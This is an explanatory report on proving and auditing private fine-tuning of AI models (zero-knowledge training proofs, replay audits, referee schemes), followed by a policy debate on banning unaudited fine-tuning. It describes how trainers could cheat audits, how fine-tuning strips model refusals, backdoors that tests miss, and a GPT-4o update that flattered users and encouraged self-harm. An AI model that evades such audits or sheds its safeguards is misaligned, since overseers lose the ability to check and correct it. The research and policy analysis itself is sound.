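1. The trainer hashes each example together with labels for its source, licence and topic. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single hash remains. It publishes this hash along with hashes of the base model and of a list of rules, such as the learning rate and the largest permitted share of medical examples.
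2. A published random seed determines which examples go into each training step. The trainer can also keep the selection secret and prove only that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
3. For each step, the trainer proves that it started from the current weights, calculated the adjustment by the declared formula and arrived at the next weights. Each proof includes hashes of the weights before and after, so consecutive proofs have to fit together.
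4. The trainer folds the proofs together. A program checks two of them and produces one proof that both were valid. Each round of folding halves the number, so 1,000 step proofs become one after ten rounds.
5. The verifier checks the last proof against the hashes from the first step and the hash of the finished model.

When a dataset of 200,000 examples is hashed in pairs, 18 hashes are enough to show that an example belongs to it. Akgül and colleagues report a final proof of about 4 MB that a laptop can verify in a fifth of a second. When they secretly changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed. In another test, an auditor who saw none of the medical examples confirmed that they had stayed under a limit of 5 percent.

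The proof covers arithmetic on rounded whole numbers, because the mathematics doesn't work with the floating-point numbers that AI chips normally use. The trainer therefore has to release the model that this rounded arithmetic produces. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, that model was 2 to 3 percent worse at predicting text.

### The cost of proving 1,000 steps

Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, so proving 1,000 steps would take 4.7 to 8.7 hours. A hospital consortium could easily accept that delay, but other proof systems are much slower.

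Liao and colleagues, whose system later papers call VeriLoRA, measured 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, plus 156 to 554 seconds to produce the commitments. Older systems proved the training of much smaller networks. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote in *zkDL* that they knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proof of training that could handle millions of parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 system Kaizen needs 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10 million parameters.

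| System | Parameters | Time per step | Time for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million | Under 1 second | Under 17 minutes |
| Kaizen | 10 million | 882 seconds | 245 hours |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion | 278–803 seconds, with commitments | 77–223 hours |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 4.7–8.7 hours |

There are good reasons to doubt the last row. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of proving costs, lists the model's size as not reported, and training a small model would be much easier to prove. Akgül and colleagues use 64 examples per step by default, while Liao and colleagues use one. Yet Akgül and colleagues report taking about a seventh of the time that Liao and colleagues need for their smallest model, before counting commitments. Extra graphics processors could explain only part of the difference. Akgül and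 colleagues also attribute Kaizen to the wrong people, and they count 10,000 steps in a pass over the data, although 200,000 examples in groups of 64 make only 3,125.

The VeriLoRA figures are safer to plan with because Xia and colleagues ran the software themselves, although one of them also helped write it. They needed 327 seconds to prove one training step with a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 2,048 tokens. They estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

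If the consortium trains on 16 examples per step and proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving 1,000 steps would take roughly 1,200 to 3,600 hours on one data-centre chip, or $2,500 to $7,100 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many chips can share the work after training ends. A consortium that needs a regulator's approval could afford this, but few hobbyists would pay that much to show a stranger that they had followed the rules.

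None of these systems has proved the training of a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 58 times as many. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make frontier training about 500,000 times as expensive. It proposes proving only randomly chosen steps and comparing them with network traffic recorded by an auditor's device. It estimates that this would add less than 10 percent to the cost of training, and that a working version is about three years away. But the design is for pretraining in a single data centre, so it would be of little use to a group of strangers fine-tuning over the internet. It also doesn't yet handle models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their weights for each token.

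The computing time that proofs need could fall quickly. Proofs that a model was *used* correctly are easier to produce than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list one such system that needs about 0.4 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. A newer one from the company Attestable needs 0.02 seconds per token for a 31-billion-parameter model, though on a faster chip.

### Logs that an auditor can partly re-run

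A trainer can avoid most of this overhead by keeping a detailed log and letting an auditor repeat parts of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor re-runs some of the segments between saves, starting with those where the weights changed most.

The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, because computers round after every addition. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, so proof-of-learning has to accept results that are close but not identical. Fang and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can exploit this tolerance. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026)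 explains that a cheater can keep every deviation small enough to pass and let the deviations accumulate.

Proof-of-training-data (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) relies on the fact that language models briefly fit text they have just seen better than other text. A verifier can use this to check that the trainer used the declared data at roughly the declared time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) says the method is bad at finding undeclared data, because the declared data leaves its usual traces whether or not the trainer adds anything else. Undeclared data is what an auditor of private fine-tuning would worry about. In a simplified comparison, *OVIG* (2026) reports that tampering within the limits of proof-of-training-data achieved its aim 86 percent of the time, but never did under proof-of-learning with every step re-run.

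*ReplayAudit* removes the tolerance by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order, so that an honest re-run matches the log exactly. The trainer seals the log before learning which steps the auditor will check. If the trainer cheated on $k$ of $N$ steps and the auditor checks $s$ at random, the chance of hitting at least one bad step is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

If 5 of 200 training steps are bad, ten random checks have a 23 percent chance of catching at least one, and raising that chance to 90 percent takes 74 checks. Ten checks would miss a single bad step 95 percent of the time.

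In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed. At the eighth, the log recorded an update of size zero, but re-running the step gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Concentrating on steps with unusual log entries cut audit time by at least half when the trainer had cheated by raising the learning rate. It made audits 38 percent longer when the trainer had skipped updates, which left no obvious trace in the log.

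The fixed order of addition slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, and the auditor needs the same type of chip and software as the trainer. Privacy is a bigger obstacle for hospitals, because the auditor must see the weights and training examples for every step it repeats. *Trusting What You Cannot See* avoids this exposure by repeating the steps inside a TEE. Its logs are smaller for adapters because the trainer stores the frozen base model only once.

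Liu and Sharma instead put the checking program on the trainer's own machine. It takes a quick fingerprint of the weights after every step, re-runs about 1 percent of the steps as training proceeds, and writes a signed record. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model take at most 19 percent longer. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being checked, a trainer who cheats on 300 steps has a 95 percent chance of being caught. The method catches undeclared additions as well as omissions. But its fast version depends on scrambled code that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate, and someone fine-tuning at home could spend months reverse-engineering it, as they could with a TEE.

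### Letting a referee settle disputes

Trainers can also check each other. In Verde, which Arun and colleagues published in 2025, several providers do the same job separately and record hashes along the way. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result. If two providers' hashes differ, a referee compares their hashes at the midpoint to see whether they had already diverged, then at the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement in 1,000 steps. The referee re-runs that step to see who got it wrong.

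The client needs at least one honest provider but doesn't have to know which one. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's 2024 scheme, optimistic verifiable training, uses a single trainer and a third party who repeats the training and objects if the result differs.

Both schemes need exact reproducibility. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained so that anyone can re-run any step of its pretraining on an ordinary processor, an Apple chip or a consumer Nvidia card and get identical results. This made its main matrix multiplications run several times slower than usual.

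Anyone can challenge OPEN-1B's training because its data is public, but a second trainer can't repeat a hospital's training without its patient records. Dispute schemes therefore suit an open network that trains on public text, where strangers have the data and a reason to catch one another cheating, but do little for the private fine-tuning that is hardest to audit.

Zero-knowledge proofs protect the data much better, but they don't usually keep the training procedure secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier needs to know the procedure to check it.

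| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the trainer must reveal | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The mathematics and the proof software | The procedure, but no data or weights | About 1,000 times the training time |
| Sampled re-runs, as in *ReplayAudit* | That the sample includes a bad step if there are any | Data and weights for the steps in the sample | 13–50% slower training, plus the re-runs |
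| Training Witnesses | Scrambled code on the trainer's machine | Starting and final weights, and fingerprints of the data | Up to 19% more time |
| Dispute scheme | At least one honest trainer or challenger, and the referee | All the data, to whoever repeats the training | A second training run and slower arithmetic |

### Keeping one hidden update within bounds

In a federation, a proof can be useful even if it covers much less than a whole training run. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator can't see whether hospital B clipped its update to the agreed limit, but B can use commitments to prove that it did.

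Suppose the limit allows changes from −4 to 3 in each weight, and B's update to one weight is 3. B adds 4 to get 7, which is 111 in binary, and commits to each of the three digits. It proves that each digit $b$ is 0 or 1 by proving that $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1. The coordinator combines the three commitments into a commitment to $4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0$ and checks that it contains B's update plus 4. A harmful update of 23 would become 27, which needs five binary digits, so B couldn't complete the proof with three.

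B must also show that the masked number it sends contains this same update. Because commitments can be added together, the coordinator can check that the update and the masks sum to the number B sent, without opening the commitments. To limit the size of the whole update, as clipping does, B proves that the squares of its entries sum to at most $S^2$. B has to commit to every number in the update, which is a lot of work for an adapter with millions of entries.

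Akgül and colleagues suggest having participants prove a random selection of their training steps. In a simulation with 200 participants, verifying 10 percent of the steps exposed a tampered learning rate within two rounds more than 99 percent of the time.

A limit on the size of each update stops one hospital from overwhelming the others in a single round, but it doesn't stop a hospital from pushing the model in a harmful direction by the maximum amount in every round. It also doesn't identify unsafe participants like those in Ye and colleagues' experiments, whose updates looked much like honest ones.

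### A valid proof for a harmful model

A complete proof of fine-tuning establishes that a model came from a specific base model, through a specific procedure, using data with a specific fingerprint and specific provable properties. It does not establish anything else, including that the model is safe.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer patients' questions. Its regulator requires an approved base model, a rank-8 adapter, a fixed learning rate, properly licensed data and no examples that a published toxicity classifier would reject. The company's 6,000 examples are polite, well written and correctly licensed, but their medical advice is wrong. The training obeys every rule, so a proof of compliance is valid. Yet Turner and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave often, even on subjects unrelated to medicine.

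The proof system worked correctly here, because no rule required the advice to be right. *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes from its scope harmful data that the trainer has openly committed to. Labels have the same weakness. If the company marks a stolen record as licensed, the commitment preserves the false label. An outside party, such as the licence holder, would have to sign each record before anyone could put much trust in its label.

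The regulator could add a rule about the finished model's behaviour. Liang and colleagues propose a way to prove a test score without revealing the weights. The trainer commits to the finished model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the weights to the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof would take about 131 seconds per text of 512 tokens, or 36 hours for 1,000 texts. These times are estimated from separate measurements of the main operations, and the full proof would take somewhat longer.

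A test like this would probably expose the medical model, since it misbehaves so often, but it would still miss a backdoor. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety. If the company gives the auditor a copy of the weights, ordinary testing is far cheaper and lets the auditor follow up on anything odd.

### Writing a rule precise enough to prove

A computer can prove only what someone has defined exactly, such as "at most 5 percent of the examples have a medical label." A rule like "the model must not help anyone make a nerve agent" is too vague to prove until someone replaces it with a particular classifier, a list of test questions and a pass mark. The proof then shows only that the model passed that test, even if the test is flawed.

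For a hospital consortium, a medical regulator could write such rules with help from doctors and cryptographers. They would also have to settle technical details, such as how much rounding error to allow. Akgül and colleagues found that strict limits slow the proof down and loose ones make it less meaningful. For general-purpose models, no one is an obvious choice to write the rules. A developer knows the system best but has an interest in easy rules, while a government could use them to exclude data it dislikes. A similar risk arises with client-side scanning.

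The easiest rules to prove also tend to be the least informative about harm. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with limits on training compute, because a proof can count operations, but compute is a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning. The learning rate and the rank of an adapter are just as easy to prove, but an auditor can infer very little from them about what the model learned.

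Publishing the rules also makes them easier to evade. A trainer can privately run the official classifier and rewrite training examples until they pass, so some of the tests should stay secret until the trainer has committed to the model.

### When nobody supplies a proof

An auditor can currently infer very little from a missing proof, because almost nobody who fine-tunes a model produces one, and nobody can produce one for the largest models. Treating a missing proof as a sign of guilt would implicate nearly every honest trainer.

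A proof would matter more when the trainer needs something from whoever asks for it. A hospital regulator could refuse to approve a model without a proof, and a website that hosts models could label those that have one. Either could work without anyone inspecting private computers. As with attestation, though, a dishonest trainer could still fine-tune a copy further and keep it for private use.

An authority cannot demand a proof for a training run it does not know about. AI chips could store occasional snapshots of the weights they process, and inspectors could then ask for the training history of each snapshot, but the authority would need to know who owns the chips and have access to them. This might be practical for a few hundred data centres, but not for millions of home computers.

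## The arguments for permitting and for prohibiting unaudited fine-tuning

A general audit requirement would apply to everyone who fine-tunes a capable model, including people who have done nothing suspicious. The dispute over whether that would be justified is about values as well as evidence.

Most people with a public position on unaudited fine-tuning were arguing about a related question, whether developers should release the weights of capable models at all. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter also signed by Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and others, urges American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed too, and that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, did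 not sign. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release.

Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the Trump adviser David Sacks warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Few of these people have written about private fine-tuning, but their views on who may have a model's weights imply a good deal about who may change them.

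### The argument for permission

Opponents of exceptional access developed most of this argument for encryption. Applied to fine-tuning, it runs:

1. Building in access for inspectors weakens security for everyone.
2. A channel for auditing private fine-tuning is access of this kind.
3. Determined wrongdoers will avoid it.
4. The harm it prevents is smaller than the harm it does.

So the law should not require it.

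The comparison with encryption is an old one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that governments might end up controlling them in similar ways. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, agrees on the similarities but thinks the national security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people now discuss for AI. There are other differences too:

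| | Private messages | Private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can't see | What people told each other | What someone taught a model, and what it can now do |
| Why an authority wants to look | Usually to investigate a suspect | Usually to prevent harm before there is a suspect |
| Who else has a readable copy | The other people in the conversation | Often nobody |
| What a misused inspection channel exposes | Conversations | Training data, and perhaps the weights |

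The second row matters most. An audit meant to prevent harm has to cover people no one suspects, so it is more like client-side scanning than a wiretap.

### Inspection channels as targets

The theft of wiretap records from American telephone companies supports the claim that giving inspectors access creates a target for attackers. Signal, which runs an encrypted messaging app, argues more broadly in a published keynote that nobody can undermine a network in one place without undermining it everywhere, so a British law could endanger Belarusian exiles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that an agency monitoring AI chips might have extensive information about companies and the public, and perhaps the power to stop their work. It adds that hackers would want to take over the agency's systems even if the agency behaved perfectly.

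Defenders of inspection can object that devices already contain such openings. Apple can send new software to every iPhone, and anyone who took over its update system could do enormous damage, yet few people want to abolish updates. Critics can reply that updates repair flaws, so the owner gets some security in return for the risk, whereas an inspector's channel offers the owner much less.

Audits create security risks for everyone only under some designs. A reporting feature in every copy of a popular training program would expose all the program's users to the same flaw, but a medical regulator who visits one hospital and tests its model on the hospital's own server doesn't make anyone else's server easier to attack.

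### Whether a proof is a form of access

A zero-knowledge proof that every update stayed within a limit is hard to call access in the sense that worried critics of key escrow. Exceptional access lets an authority read data, but the proof shows the authority only that the updates stayed within the limit, and a thief could not use it to recover a patient's record.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which chips keep a cryptographic log of their work that the owner later shows to an inspector. It compares this to nuclear agreements, which have relied on ways to verify facts about weapons without revealing their secrets. Unlike the target of a wiretap, the owner knows about each disclosure and takes part in it.

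The best objection is that an authority with the power to demand proofs could use them to work out what a private dataset contains. Each yes-or-no proof reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen proofs could distinguish $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible datasets. The authority could ask whether a dataset mentions a certain politician, then a certain town, then a certain date. An unlimited right to choose the next property comes close to access to the data, even though one proof of a fixed property does not amount to access. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) raises the same worry about AI assistants that can read encrypted messages, since someone could use access built for good purposes to track people.

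A law could limit this by fixing the list of properties and requiring a new vote to extend it. The more people trust legislators, the more such a law would reassure them, but the history of scanning is some reason for caution.

Another objection is based on individual rights. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes a common view in AI ethics that individuals have a right to use and build AI systems without government oversight. Someone who holds this view will oppose an audit even if a perfect zero-knowledge proof keeps the trainer's data private, because the trainer still needs the authority's approval.

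Supporters of private verification answer that governments may impose oversight anyway. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that major governments will probably do so in some form if they come to regard AI as comparable to nuclear technology. Hardware designed for privacy could then make the oversight less intrusive. This is a good reason to develop the technology but a weaker reason to require it now, because governments find oversight easier to impose once it looks cheap and harmless.

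### The people an audit would miss

A person who fine-tunes a model for an attack can delete the screening program or not report the run. The Next Web argues more generally that restrictions on capable models take the capability only from people who follow the rules.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated attackers. These attackers are also the people most likely to evade an audit. Levy and Robinson's experience that many criminals use convenient services carelessly suggests an objection, but such carelessness is less likely among these attackers.

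Even so, the claim covers only deliberate harm. A hospital that has accidentally weakened its model's refusals has no reason to hide this, and an audit might reveal the problem. Supporters of permission can say that the hospital could get the same benefit by testing the model itself or hiring someone to test it. That works if the hospital knows it should test, but an audit requirement would also cover hospitals that don't know this.

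A rule can also be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. Locks and passport checks are useful even though skilled criminals get past them. The more an attacker depends on rented chips or other people's help, the more likely it is that some chip providers or helpers will follow the rules.

### What an audit requirement would cost

According to Vermeer's history of encryption controls, the controls failed to stop motivated users, and they probably reduced American software companies' sales and damaged people's trust in the government. He advises policymakers to be wary of any approach that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

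*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. Apple also responded to an order by withdrawing a security feature in Britain. In both cases, the company couldn't or wouldn't apply the order selectively, so people the order was not aimed at lost access to a product or feature.

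An audit requirement could have a similar effect on hospitals. If complying cost more than the model was worth, hospitals would stop fine-tuning or send their records to a large provider that could handle the paperwork. Relying on large providers would also concentrate control over AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing this concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

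None of this shows that prohibiting unaudited fine-tuning would do more harm than good, because the good depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Abelson and colleagues could point to specific harms from weakened encryption and compare them with crimes the police had trouble solving. For fine-tuning, most of the harm on both sides is still hypothetical. The claim that prohibition would do more harm than good is plausible for a rule that covers every laptop, but much harder to defend for one that covers a few laboratories training the strongest open-weight models on biology.

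### The argument for prohibition

1. Fine-tuning can remove a capable model's safeguards.
2. Once someone has copied such a model, nobody can recall it.
3. Only checks made beforehand can prevent severe harm.
4. Privacy does not cover making dangerous tools.

So the law should not allow fine-tuning that nobody can check.

Hardly anyone prominent defends this whole argument. The nearest public position is in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, which argues that mandatory safety reviews need a ban on dangerous models that fail them, including open-weight ones. That would restrict what developers release but wouldn't directly restrict what users do in private. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that a few have proposed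 policies that would rule them out but treat this as collateral damage.

The individual premises have much wider support than the conclusion. Even the companies that signed the July letter concede that modified versions of an open model are "difficult to trace or reverse."

### Safeguards that users can remove

Tests leave little doubt that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them within minutes. But it argues that the problem isn't specific to open weights. Qi and colleagues had removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping weights secret solves only part of the problem.

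A supporter of prohibition can accept this and point out that a provider can inspect the training data, watch how customers use the model, and close an account. Those checks sometimes fail, as researchers showed by training GPT-4 in a cipher, but nobody has comparable information about a run on a private machine.

A stronger objection is that some of the most capable open-weight models refuse almost nothing even before fine-tuning. For these models, the case for prohibiting fine-tuning has to rest on the risk that it adds dangerous skills, and the evidence for that is thinner.

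### Models that nobody can recall

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not recall the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way. People were downloading that model over 3 million times a month, and their copies would still work if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

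Published models cannot be recalled, but a privately fine-tuned model may have only one copy. If police seize the computer with a warrant, they may be able to remove the model completely. If the base model was already public, the irreversible step was its original release, which happened before the private training started.

Supporters of prohibition reply that private models can become public very quickly. An adapter's owner, or someone who steals it, can post it online in seconds. An audit before then might be the last chance to stop the adapter from spreading.

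One reason for calm, according to Kryś and colleagues, is that anyone who wants to run a capable model for many users still needs specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres where authorities can intervene. But a network that ran models across volunteers' machines with no central control would remove that option. Developers are working on such networks, and Kryś and colleagues report that these developers recognise the lack of an off-switch but have no clear solution.

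### Substitutes for an audit

The claim that *only* prior checks can prevent severe harm is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. When police couldn't decrypt messages, they found readable copies elsewhere. Similarly, investigators who can't inspect a model may be able to watch for the other things an attack requires.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a person who wants to release a disease needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, track who obtains dangerous materials, and hire trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work the same way whether the attacker learned from a private model, a public one or a textbook.

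Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. These firms can't see a model running in someone's home, but an attacker may still rent chips or use a closed model for part of the work, and a cloud company or AI provider might notice.

Hacking offers fewer such opportunities, because an attacker may need only a computer and a connection. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on stronger defences, including rewards for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. They note that software for finding vulnerabilities automatically has outperformed unaided humans for years, has remained free for anyone to use, and has become one of the defenders' main tools.

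Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes a way to organise these efforts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The strongest closed models show what everyone will soon be able to do, which gives society time to prepare. She calls this period an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to improve disease detection, stockpile protective equipment and help companies that run critical infrastructure strengthen their security. She would also accept limited measures to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the open release of new capabilities.

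Amodei replies that defenders may not be able to keep up in biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. If the materials are that easy to get, tracking them won't help much either.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. She also says a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. This could happen through private fine-tuning, and there would have been no warning from the developer's closed model. Even the usual warning for cyber abilities is only months long.

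Developers can also test a model before release, which doesn't require auditing each private run. OpenAI, for example, tried to make gpt-oss harmful through fine-tuning before releasing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing an open-weight model's worst case requires analysing its risks under malicious fine-tuning. Such a test doesn't intrude on users, but its result can go out of date if someone later has better data or a better training method than the testers did.

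So severe harm can in principle be prevented without auditing private training, though no one can guarantee that the alternatives will be enough. Supporters of prohibition would therefore have to weaken this premise to say that checking private fine-tuning beforehand adds important protection that other measures lack. That weaker claim is plausible for biology but uncertain for hacking.

### Messages that inform and tools that act

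The claim that privacy doesn't cover making dangerous tools depends on what kind of thing a model is. People who see models as expression tend to think of privacy and free speech, while people who see them as machines tend to think of product safety and weapons law.

American courts faced a similar question about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused permission. A federal appeals court held that his source code was protected speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which ended without a new appeals ruling. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

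Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't look at billions of weights and say what they mean. People use weights to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, everything would be speech about itself.

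The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, disagrees. It argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old limits on encryption, because people need such tools to communicate and create, though it accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told the US government in 2024 that courts might find export controls on published weights unconstitutional.

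Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive about the model file, but what a model can do also depends on what it is connected to. A fine-tuned model that explains a chemistry textbook gives its user information, much as a book would. The same model, with its weights unchanged, can carry out an attack if it is connected to a network and allowed to run programs.

Classifying a model wouldn't settle the matter. American export law already restricts some technical information about weapons, and Just Security notes that current models can probably generate such information. The law also protects some dangerous speech. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Congress considered a bill that would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

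Privacy works similarly for tools. People can make almost anything in a home workshop without telling the government. The law forbids making some things, such as bombs, but police need evidence before they can search the workshop. Privacy therefore usually protects people from having to prove that they aren't making a dangerous tool, but it doesn't give them a right to make one.

The argument for prohibition starts from the fact that *dangerous* tools lack protection and concludes that no one may make an *unchecked* tool. Its defenders can justify the step only by saying that a model is different from other things people make at home, because one mistake about who is harmless could lead to a very large number of deaths.

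### The burden of proof when disasters are rare

A simple calculation shows why this disagreement is so hard to settle. Let $p$ be the yearly probability that unaudited fine-tuning causes a catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it does, $q$ the share of that risk an audit would remove, and $C$ the yearly cost of the audit, including lost privacy and freedom. On expected value alone, an audit is worthwhile if

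$$p\,q\,L > C$$

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and an audit would remove a tenth of the risk. If the yearly probability of the catastrophe without an audit, $p$, is one in a hundred, the audit saves an average of 1,000 lives a year. If $p$ is one in a million, it saves an average of one life every ten years. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and the benefit is 10,000 times larger under the first than under the second.

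Experience won't soon show how risky unaudited fine-tuning is. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to 26 percent a year. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 years without one, and the models would have changed greatly long before then. Whichever side has the burden of proof is therefore likely to lose the argument.

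Kapoor and Narayanan think the government must justify restrictions, and that its justification must be especially strong if a measure restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, falls on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An audit requirement for all private fine-tuning would do the first two, though a legislature could avoid the third. Abundance Institute (2024) would go further and rely on punishing concrete harm and compensating for it after it occurs.

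Punishment works poorly in the worst cases, because it won't deter an attacker who expects to die and no court could compensate the victims of a pandemic. According to R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, a 2024 US Commerce Department report found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting model weights, but did not rule out future restrictions. That leaves the government to justify any restrictions for now, though new evidence could shift that burden. Amodei would instead require developers of the most capable models to submit to tests, and would base any restrictions on the results.

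The evidence has changed since 2024. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that government AI institutes and leading developers now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. That doesn't provide a value for $p$, let alone for the part due to private fine-tuning.

Alexander argues instead that advocates should push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late, because people rarely agree to prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one. He thinks misuse of open-weight models mostly doesn't meet this condition. He notes that non-state bioterrorists have usually killed nobody, and he expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. On his view, an attack that killed two people would therefore lead to a ban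 long before an attack that killed millions could happen.

He acknowledges that attacks may be too rare to provide this warning. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took three months and attackers made an attempt every two years on average, the chance of no attempt during that period would be roughly one in three. The numbers are invented, but they show how much his argument depends on slow progress or frequent attacks.

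It also assumes that the government could still do something useful after the warning. A ban would stop new releases, but people could continue to fine-tune the weights they already had.

### A private diary and a possible pathogen

Suppose a woman has kept a diary for twenty years. She uses it to train an adapter for a small model on her phone, so that the assistant can remind her of things she has forgotten and help her write letters in her own voice. The adapter and the model never leave the phone.

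Almost any audit of the content would hurt a woman who fine-tunes an assistant on her diary. An inspector who read the training data would be reading the diary, and one who had the adapter could ask the assistant about her marriage. She could use a company's fine-tuning service, which checks what customers upload, but according to a Lawfare article on OpenAI's service, her data would then have to be stored on the provider's servers. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the diary secret, but it would have no dangerous property to rule out, because the model couldn't give anyone much help with severe harm even if the training removed all its refusals.

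The argument for permission is strongest here, and the argument for prohibition barely applies. Someone who still wanted an audit would have to argue that the authority can't know the diary really is one without checking.

Suppose the same owner used the same diary and phone to fine-tune a different base model, which could help its user design a pathogen if its refusals were gone. Her purpose would be just as innocent, but harmless training can weaken refusals, so she might end up with a dangerous assistant without knowing it. The risk comes from the base model and whoever gets hold of the phone, so an inspector would learn almost nothing about it from reading her diary.

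In a last variation, the owner trains the capable model on laboratory records so that it can design a pathogen. From outside, his phone looks the same as hers. Supporters of prohibition will say that the law can't leave such training unchecked, because he may have the design before anyone can tell the two phones apart. Supporters of permission will answer that he still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and that he is the person least likely to submit to an audit.

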